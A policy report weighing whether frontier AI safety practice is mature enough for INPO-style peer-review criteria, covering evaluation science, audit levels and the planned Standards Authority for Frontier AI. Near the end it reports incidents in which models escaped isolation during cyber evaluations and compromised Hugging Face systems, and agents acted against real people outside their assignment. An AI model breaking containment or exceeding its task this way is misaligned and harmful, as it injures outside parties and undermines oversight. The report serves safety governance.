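# Whether frontier AI safety practice is mature enough for peer-review performance criteria

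## INPO's written criteria and the proposed AI counterpart

The companies that run US nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit organisation in Atlanta, in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to each plant, compares what they see with written performance objectives and criteria, and tells the plant's owner what needs to improve. The industry calls this peer review because the teams include staff from other companies' plants.

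Some people want a body like INPO for the companies that build the most capable AI models. It would need its own criteria, and AI safety practice may not be settled enough to base them on. Criteria written too early could lock in immature or disputed methods, but without any, visiting reviewers would have little to go on except their own opinions.

### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged the standing of every company that owned a reactor. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which put much of the blame on people and organisations rather than equipment. Operators had poor training and confusing procedures, and a warning from a similar event at another plant had never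 reached them. The commission wanted the federal regulator reformed and the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. INPO became the industry's means of doing so. The utilities had a selfish reason to pay for it, since an accident at one badly run plant would bring political and financial trouble to well-run plants too.

The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses reactors, writes binding rules, and can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down. INPO has no such powers, and its criteria have a different aim. The NRC's rules set a minimum, whereas INPO's *Guidelines for Performance Improvement at Nuclear Power Stations* (INPO 05-005, 2005) lists among the marks of a good plant that it "avoids being driven solely by compliance to minimum acceptable standards".

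### How the criteria work

Timothy Polich, an NRC engineer, gave an outside account of INPO's process after the NRC sent him to accompany an INPO team at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin in September 1990. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (1991) describes a hierarchy of INPO documents. Each performance objective, at the top, is a broad statement of the result a plant should achieve in one area of its work, such as maintenance. The performance criteria beneath it specify what reviewers should look for. INPO wrote both the objectives and the criteria, and the member utilities agreed to them.

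The criteria under each objective are evidence for judging whether a plant meets it. A plant can satisfy an objective without meeting every criterion, and it can meet every criterion and still fall short of the objective.

Further documents support the criteria, and they differ in how firmly they bind a plant:

- Guidelines give detailed advice on meeting the objectives and criteria. INPO expects plants to meet their intent.
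- Good Practices describe programmes that have worked at one or more utilities. No plant has to copy them.
- How To's tell INPO's own evaluators what to look for in a given area. The utilities do not see them.

INPO 05-005 is a fair example of how the guidelines are written. On standards, for instance, INPO wrote that stations avoid comparing themselves only with their own past practice or with sister plants, and that outsiders periodically join their self-assessment teams. INPO gave no number or fixed interval here, so a reviewer cannot check a station against a figure, but can ask who came, what they noticed and whether anything changed as a result.

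The same document makes clear that INPO cares more about the purpose than the method. In the foreword, INPO asks member utilities to implement the intent of the guidelines but accepts that "how the intent is met may vary". For example, some stations set up special boards of senior managers to review corrective actions. INPO described the benefits of these boards at some length but added that other means can achieve equally effective management oversight. INPO issued the guideline as a preliminary version, which an industry committee had helped to write, and planned to revise it after about a year of use.

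This matters for AI because the worry that criteria will freeze practice is mainly about prescribed methods. A criterion that states a purpose and leaves the method open is less likely to go out of date, but it also gives the reviewer more to decide.

### Two weeks at Point Beach

Before the team arrived, its manager visited the site for a day, and INPO staff in Atlanta compiled a report on the plant's operating record, its last evaluation and what the utility had done in response. The evaluators then wrote a plan for each of eight areas, including operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and training.

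Eighteen of the team's 22 members stayed for the full two weeks. They followed maintenance jobs from start to finish where time allowed and interviewed everyone from mechanics to managers. They also aimed to walk through the entire plant, including high-radiation areas, and wrote each defect they saw on a blue index card. In what INPO called a "challenge", the maintenance evaluators picked between 25 and 75 of these cards and asked plant staff whether they had already recorded each problem and when they expected to have it fixed. The challenge showed whether staff knew about the condition of the equipment, which a count of defects would not have shown.

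The evaluators only recorded facts on site and began their assessment after returning to Atlanta. They reserved the word "finding" for the final report and presented anything they told the plant's staff as the view of the whole team. In Atlanta, qualified colleagues and a department manager reviewed each proposed finding, partly for consistency, and could drop findings or add new ones. INPO's senior management also had to agree. About two weeks after the visit, INPO's representatives returned to discuss the results with the utility's senior managers, who could correct errors. The utility then responded to each finding in writing. It had to send INPO a progress letter six months after the final report and a second one six weeks before the next evaluation.

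Polich thought well of the team, but some of his remarks point to limits in the method. The evaluators' field notes were accurate but did not always convey how serious the facts were. INPO also had no procedure to ensure that a team covered every performance objective. It assumed that observation would reveal problems and that trained evaluators would connect them to the right objective. In the NRC's own maintenance inspections, by contrast, inspectors had a tree of elements to cover at every utility and had to decide what to do about any they left out. NRC inspectors also raised safety problems with workers immediately, while INPO's evaluators sometimes waited a day or two to learn whether they had seen an isolated lapse or a pattern, unless they saw imminent danger.

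Much of the system's success therefore depended on the evaluators rather than the text. They had significant experience in their fields, and INPO trained and qualified them before relying on their judgement. An AI body that copied the documents but lacked such evaluators would benefit much less.

INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, which puts pressure on those whose plants rate poorly. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs a utility money. The judgements behind the ratings have to meet a higher standard than friendly advice does, because a company will tolerate a debatable suggestion from a visiting colleague more readily than a debatable rating that raises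 its premiums.

### What an AI reviewer would have to review

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The term most often refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). These companies compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 served separate territories. This difference matters for peer review because a reviewer on loan from another developer would see a rival's secrets.

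The closest thing these companies have to written criteria is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. The *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which presents the findings of an international panel of experts, reports that twelve companies published one in 2025 but cautions that "implementation can be mixed". A typical framework sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, lists shared elements that include conditions for halting deployment or development when a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, a timetable for testing, and internal and external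 oversight. These headings could serve as INPO-style objectives with little editing, but it is harder to write the level below, which would describe what a reviewer should expect to see.

Much of that lower level would concern safety evaluations. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computer systems, or behaves in an unsafe way. The result depends heavily on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A low score alone does not show whether the model cannot do the task or the testers did not try hard enough. To address this, developers state that they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model, and METR found such full elicitation among the common elements.

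A best practice is a way of working that practitioners recommend but that no recognised standards body has adopted. A standard is a document produced through a recognised process that an assessor can use to check conformity. Safety frameworks are company policies, so they are not standards in this sense, although they overlap with some. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies points where they agree and differ. INPO's Good Practices were best practice and INPO labelled them as such, which let it circulate a promising method without requiring anyone to adopt it.

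### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The body that the leading developers have planned is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes violations, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a similar independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a similar proposal. Later that month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and government could soon converge on the FINRA model.

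A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead on their own. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

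The Information made the plan's details public on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter. The three companies intended to create the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors become certified. Stan pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the body's enforcement powers remained undefined.

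李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller summary of the same reporting in Chinese, adds that the authority would spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to do all of it. The membership was also unclear. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing, and could include those companies later.

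As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched. Meanwhile, the three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had gone back to asking for government action. All three called for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

Choosing FINRA over INPO as a model means that practice has to be more settled. FINRA checks firms against rules, which must be definite enough for a firm to know in advance whether it complies. An auditor with a certificate needs similarly definite criteria. INPO's criteria can be vaguer because an experienced team interprets them and the plant's managers can argue back. AI practice might therefore be settled enough for INPO's approach even if it is too unsettled for FINRA's.

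Akhil Bhardwaj advocated the nuclear model in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for the magazine Live Science. He argued that the largest AI firms are "hostages of one another", since one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest to follow, and that the nuclear industry faced a similar problem and managed to regulate itself. He called government regulation essential and did not offer self-regulation as a replacement. The parallel with the utilities after Three Mile Island explains why AI companies might want to inspect one another, but it leaves open whether they know what to inspect for.

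### What "mature enough" means

Neither INPO's documents nor the plans for an AI authority set a threshold for when a practice is mature enough for a written criterion. The rest of this report uses four questions, called the maturity tests, as a working definition, each based on something a reviewer needs.

1. Do practitioners agree on the practice? If half the industry rejects it, a reviewer who cites it is only taking sides.
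2. Do different assessors reach the same finding? If they do not, the result depends on who happened to visit, and neither a rating nor an insurance premium can fairly rest on it.
3. Is there evidence that the practice reduces harm? Without it, a reviewer may push a company into work that leaves its models as dangerous as they were.
4. Will the practice stay valid until the next review? If it will not, the reviewer returns to check the company against a danger that has since changed.

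The answers may depend on whether a criterion concerns process or outcomes. A process criterion covers how an organisation works, such as whether someone independent reviews each decision to release a model. An outcome criterion covers a measured result, such as a test score or incident rate. Two developers could agree that release decisions need independent review but disagree about which test scores the reviewer should consider.

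## The case that it is too early to write criteria

People who call AI safety practice immature disagree about what to do. Some would delay formal standards or certification until the science improves. Others think the immaturity is a reason to stop building more capable models, or to give the public a say in what counts as safe. An opponent of early criteria can quote all of them, but only the first group argues directly for delaying standards.

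### Criteria that depend on young tests

A criterion based on a test score can be no better than the test, and these tests are still new. Suppose a criterion requires a model to score below some limit on a test of bioweapons knowledge. If rewording the questions changes the score, then the score reflects the tester's choice of wording as well as the model's knowledge.

Developers concede much of this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2024 its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* called the metrology of AI safety, the science of measuring it, "still relatively immature" and reported little scientific consensus on how to test for particular dangers.

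The Frontier Model Forum's position has changed little since. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (August 2025) said that outside assessors had no technical standards for testing capabilities, which made their results hard to compare. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) states that "Evaluation science is still maturing" and recommends renewing tests on a schedule, because they become less useful as their questions leak into training data.

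The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises a problem that more careful testing would not solve. Even with sound methods, testers may not know what to test a general-purpose model for. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a tester can list in advance what it might get wrong. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and its abilities and dangers are much harder to specify beforehand.

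None of this led the Frontier Model Forum to recommend waiting. In its 2024 brief, it advised developers to bring in experts on each danger, try several phrasings of each question, and test the finished product as well as the underlying model. In its letter to NIST, it strongly supported bringing such testing into international standards. Those standards would apply to the Forum's own members, who may prefer ones that describe what they already do, so its support is weak evidence that the field is ready. But it does show that the people who run the tests see no contradiction between calling them immature and writing down how to run them.

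Governments are in a similar position. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge" and invited comments on a draft set of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates an international network of government testing bodies, which met in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not only models, but no settled best practice for doing so. In INPO's terms, the network had an objective but lacked criteria for meeting it. UK AISI also reports that the network has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

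A reviewer can check many of these practices without trusting any score, for instance by asking who designed the biology test and how many phrasings the testers tried. The measurement argument is therefore strong against outcome criteria but much weaker against process criteria. It still applies in part to process criteria, because if a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, an independent colleague who reviews the release decision will approve the model on bad information, even if the company ran the review properly.

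The argument is also weaker where good practice does not depend on new tests. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that many public tests of hacking ability were nearly saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to show further improvement. He also said that companies can protect their AI systems largely with established methods such as access controls and penetration testing (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

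### What reactor operators understand

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has warned for years that AI more capable than humans would probably cause their extinction. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compared developers' safety frameworks with risk management in older industries. MIRI published the essay in 2025 in a series whose authors speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

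1. Anyone who runs a dangerous technology will probably overlook some of the ways it can fail.
2. Nuclear operators can cope with this. The law requires them to understand the plant's mechanisms so deeply, and to keep so many redundant safeguards, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.
3. AI developers have no comparable understanding. They can only guess at a model's properties before they build it, and their tests afterwards show only the least it can do, since elicitation may be incomplete.
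4. Their frameworks therefore guard against dangers that somebody has already thought of and leave the rest uncounted.
5. The worst outcome is human extinction, so developers cannot simply assume that the uncounted dangers are small.
6. A developer should estimate its total risk, including the part it has not foreseen, and then either stop or state openly why continuing is worth it.

Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate of the risk would be too high to justify continuing. They want regulators to have the power to halt dangerous research, so they are not asking for a pause in rule-making while the science catches up.

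Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, the newest from March 2025, to show that they cover only foreseen dangers. Meta would consider a catastrophe only if its staff could identify a causal path to it and simulate the scenario. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, but it also promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that these two statements are hard to reconcile. None of the five companies described a process for estimating probabilities, whereas NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

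The essay's recommendations for developers are themselves process criteria. A company should be able to show its estimate of total risk, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, how much remaining risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each figure. A visiting team could check whether these estimates exist and who challenged them. Collman and colleagues would even accept disclosure in closed sessions with skilled auditors and regulators, provided someone in the room could order a halt.

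The team could not check whether the figures were right. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. That is a fair point about company decisions, but it helps little with ratings. If two reviewers disagreed about whether the true figure was 2% or 20%, they would have no accident record to settle it. A criterion could therefore require a documented estimate, but it could not yet set a maximum acceptable risk.

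The best reply to the nuclear comparison comes from Three Mile Island. Experienced visitors could have spotted the failings that the Kemeny commission blamed for the accident, such as poor training, without any advance in reactor physics. An AI company can be badly run in the same ways. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that a new industry usually needs decades of trial and error to develop sound risk management. Society could take that long with cars, which were in mass production for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt, but they do not think it can with AI.

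Their argument is a reason to be careful about giving passing grades, but it applies much less to a private list of faults to fix. INPO relied on evaluators with years of reactor experience to notice what its criteria missed. A team on loan from rival AI developers would share most of the blind spots of the company it was visiting, so a good rating from that team could reassure the public too much.

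### Standards without the deliberation

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) raises an objection that would hold even if the tests became very good. The law journal essay, by University of Michigan information scholars Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, says a standard gets its authority from being a technical document based on consensus among experts in the relevant field. These experts often work through a recognised body with rules about who takes part and how to handle opposing views. In most industries, people agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it.

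Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, the evaluation comes first and then takes the place of the standard. Developers and others release new tests one at a time, often with little outside involvement. There is so little agreement about which test suits which purpose that a company can choose the ones that make it look good. Companies nevertheless describe this work in the language of standards. For example, OpenAI presents itself as a leader in safety based on its work on child protection, bias and elections. These are partly political questions, and skill at building models does not qualify a company to settle them.

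They also describe how, from around the 1980s, small groups of private firms began writing technical standards faster by leaving out most other interested parties. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI closely fits that description.

Abdu and Jacobs are just as suspicious of the claim that AI testing is too immature for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that "the science of testing and auditing for AI systems is in its infancy". Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delay that keeps the industry's own experts in charge. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks Congress to fund research on measurement but does not ask it to hold off on rules, so the charge of delay is their inference. Still, a company that wants to avoid inspection can use the immaturity of the tests as an excuse as long as it has a say in deciding when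 they are mature.

This objection applies to process criteria as much as to outcome criteria, because three companies can privately draft a rule about release decisions as easily as a limit on a test score. But waiting would not answer it, because it concerns who writes the criteria. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want experts on the relevant harms, the people affected and the wider public to have a place in the process. They doubt that making evaluations look more like standards would help by itself, since it could hide the political choices even more.

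INPO also does poorly by their test, since the public had no part in its criteria. INPO could defend this because the NRC's rules already set the legal minimum. An AI body could defend private criteria in the same way if a public regulator set the minimum. Without such a regulator, the body's own criteria would become the minimum, and the objection that the public had no part in them would be hard to answer.

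### The UK government's caution

The clearest official advice to wait comes from the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The roadmap covers assurance firms, which check other organisations' AI systems. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in this UK market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but could not tell how good their services were. It cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

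DSIT was therefore deciding how to vouch for the inspectors. It left the certification of AI products out of scope, so its conclusions apply only indirectly to criteria for developers. It considered three options:

- **Certifying or registering individual assessors.** DSIT thought this had the most near-term promise, but that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature", since nobody had settled which skills an assessor needs.
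- **Certifying the methods that assurance firms use**, such as a bias audit. Best practice was still emerging, and DSIT warned that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". A certificate is also static, which would make it harder for a firm to change its methods as practice improved. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average.
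- **Accrediting the firms themselves.** Their services varied too much for general requirements, and there were few standards to accredit them against.

DSIT concluded that, for methods and firms, the market was "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit. It made a partial exception for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to run its work. It thought accredited certification of these systems might be the most feasible way to raise quality in the near term. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

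The UK government was thus warier of certifying how firms test AI than how they organise themselves, which again supports process criteria over outcome criteria. But certifying how firms organise themselves has a weakness, because a company can keep excellent records of poor tests. INPO's reviewers guarded against this by watching the work itself, a safeguard that certification based mainly on documents would lack.

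Some professional bodies think assessors already have standards they can use. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the chartered accountants' institute, as saying that assessors can apply existing assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 to AI. She acknowledged a debate about whether those standards are sufficient. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors are already asking for evidence of assurance before they commit money, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. techUK is a trade association that would benefit from this market's growth, but if it is right, investors and insurers will have to choose their own criteria while officials wait.

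## The case for writing criteria now

Supporters of early criteria make two separate arguments. One is that reviewers can already apply process criteria, which judge how an AI company runs itself, because people in older high-risk industries know what independent review, clear authority to stop work and honest reporting look like. The other is that tests of AI models, though immature, should be used voluntarily now and become outcome criteria with legal force once they have been shown to work.

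### Borrowing from older industries

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for judging organisations now in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as outside experts verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to information the company does not publish for both tasks.

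Auditors need settled standards to evaluate a developer's safety practices, but they can verify its claims with only the claims and the evidence for them. If a developer says that its head of safety can stop a release, the auditor can read the written authority, interview the head of safety and look for a release that she delayed. However, a company that promises little can easily pass this kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare practice with regulations and industry best practice too, and they accept that this requires "a meaningful set of safety and security standards".

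The case for writing criteria now draws on what has gone wrong in badly run companies in other industries. On this view, the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. Experience in aviation and nuclear power also showed that near-misses often come before accidents, and that a reporting system must be independent and protect the people who use it. At Three Mile Island, for example, a warning never reached the operators. Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. None of these lessons depends on measuring what a model can do.

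Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a sound finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
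- Each component is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure but the stored model is not, and a thief who copies it can run it without the safeguards.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that advanced models may do harm before any public release, through misuse by insiders, theft or their own autonomous actions. This is a related reason to look beyond products.

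Borrowing criteria from other industries has limits, however. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, emerging AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it, and most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models. A reviewer from aviation might therefore fault an AI company for departing from a method that does not suit AI. This danger is small for a criterion about who may stop a release, but greater for criteria about how a company should estimate its risks.

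### What an auditor could find

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Auditors at the higher levels see more and take less on trust. The readiness forecasts date from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that ordinary tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
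| 2, moderate | Months at least | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
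| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least a level 1 audit throughout frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to move to level 2 soon. They loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more.

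At level 1 the auditors run their own tests, read the company's documents and ask key staff who reports to whom. At level 2 they also examine release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff escalated, and they interview people in several departments to learn whether practice matches policy. They might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure. An investor or a regulator would want to know that, but it wouldn't show whether the procedure was strict enough.

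An INPO visit was about as short as a level 1 audit, but its method was closer to level 2, because the experienced evaluators relied on what they saw people do.

Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. They report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, standards were at an early stage, and few assessments looked at safety culture or how a company governs risk. Evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test models or insure against AI risks, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing.

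The evidence is also uneven. Brundage and colleagues show that outside assessment of AI already helps by citing model tests by the UK and US governments, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But their evidence for the benefits of inspecting an AI company's organisation comes mainly from other industries.

Judged by the maturity tests, criteria about organisation do well on agreement, but there is only indirect evidence that they reduce harm. Nobody has shown that two teams would reach the same finding about the same AI company. These criteria should last reasonably well, because governance, release procedures and safety culture change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing them once or twice a year, while automated systems monitor models' behaviour continuously.

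### Starting with provisional tests

The plan to begin loosely and tighten later has a prominent advocate in Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. He wants a US standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which his company later helped to plan, lacks the federal oversight. His scheme would work as follows:

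1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that reaches certain thresholds on them counts as frontier-class.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Other tests look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.
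4. Once experience has shown the assessment protocol to be "effective and robust", a model must pass it before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body would update its tests often, perhaps quarterly at first, and replace those that had become outdated or too easy. Recognised bodies review international standards only every few years, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A quarterly schedule is a serious answer to the worry that a test will become obsolete before its next review.

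Hassabis would encourage developers to publish technical details, maintain strong internal security, vet key staff and fund safety research, but the compulsory pass applies only to the model. His plan would therefore give legal force to outcome criteria, where the science is weakest, and leave the better-understood process criteria voluntary. The reason is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so a government that wants to keep that model off the market has to examine the model itself. Judged by maturity alone, though, the process criteria would be compulsory and the outcome criteria voluntary.

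### Who decides that the tests work

The essay does not specify who would judge whether the protocol is effective and robust, or on what evidence. If the standards body decided, it would be judging its own work, largely at the expense of the companies it tests. A public authority could decide instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditing, in which a non-profit body oversees the auditors under standards subject to final government approval.

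Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want neutral funders rather than AI companies to pay for specifying what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", but they treat the open questions as design requirements, not reasons for delay.

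Neutral funding would remove one source of bias, but the judges would still need evidence that the protocol works. They could have two teams test the same model separately and compare the results. They could also give testers a model trained to hide an ability and count how often the testers find it. These trials would show whether the protocol gives consistent results and whether it detects the kinds of danger planted for the test.

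They would not show that passing the protocol makes a release safer. To show that, the judges would need a record of what models did after release, and the worst harms are probably too rare to provide one. Even with a bad protocol, a year could pass without a catastrophe by luck.

The frequent updates make the proof harder. If the body replaces its tests every quarter, later models will not have to pass the same tests that justified giving the protocol legal force. The body would instead have to prove that its method of producing tests is reliable, which takes longer than proving that one test is reliable.

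The voluntary phase would also put the scheme under less pressure than a compulsory one. Developers would help write the early tests, and a bad result would not by itself keep their product off the market. Once it could, they would have a much stronger reason to train models to do well on the tests. Hassabis anticipates part of this problem and wants the body eventually to write its own tests and withhold them from the companies. For the voluntary phase to be a fair trial, the body would need to use those withheld tests before passing became compulsory.

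### Best practice before standards

The UK government's testers are more cautious. In its statement of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI argues that rapid progress in recent months has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier models. The statement came three weeks after the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. Risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing the model, and UK AISI treats new technical practices and controls to meet these challenges as the most urgent.

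Any scheme that concentrates on the last 30 days before release tests too late if a model has already attacked another company's computers during training or internal testing. OpenAI reported such an incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During its internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

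UK AISI had its own incident during a cybersecurity test, when AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took sustained action against real people outside their assignment. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. These are fairly ordinary precautions, and a visiting reviewer could have asked about each of them without waiting for a better science of evaluation.

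UK AISI hopes to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. US agencies took a similar approach the same month. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to cover today's most advanced AI systems. It sets out ten voluntary practices, such as checking and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies built on established cybersecurity guidance and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. This is close to how INPO wrote its guidelines.

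In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk with evidence for each step. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and it expects its guidelines on the contents to change.

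A safety case would be required, but the requirements for its contents would stay provisional. This is more workable than a provisional pass mark because a reviewer can check that a safety case exists, who wrote it and who challenged it, even while experts disagree about what a convincing one contains. The danger, as with certified management systems, is that the paperwork could be good even when the work it describes is poor.

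### Advice and permission to release

How mature a criterion has to be depends on what happens to a company that fails it. Brundage and colleagues apply this argument to audits. Some audits help a customer or investor make a private decision, while others have to support commitments between parties who do not trust each other. A single required level of assurance would be either too weak for the second kind or too burdensome for the first.

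A made-up example shows how much a test's use matters. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and one model in 20 is dangerous. Out of 200 models, the test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so only about a third of its 28 warnings are correct.

This test is useful to a reviewer who gives advice. It flags 28 of 200 models, and a closer look at those will find nine serious problems. If passing the test were a condition of release, it would block 19 safe models and officially pass one dangerous model.

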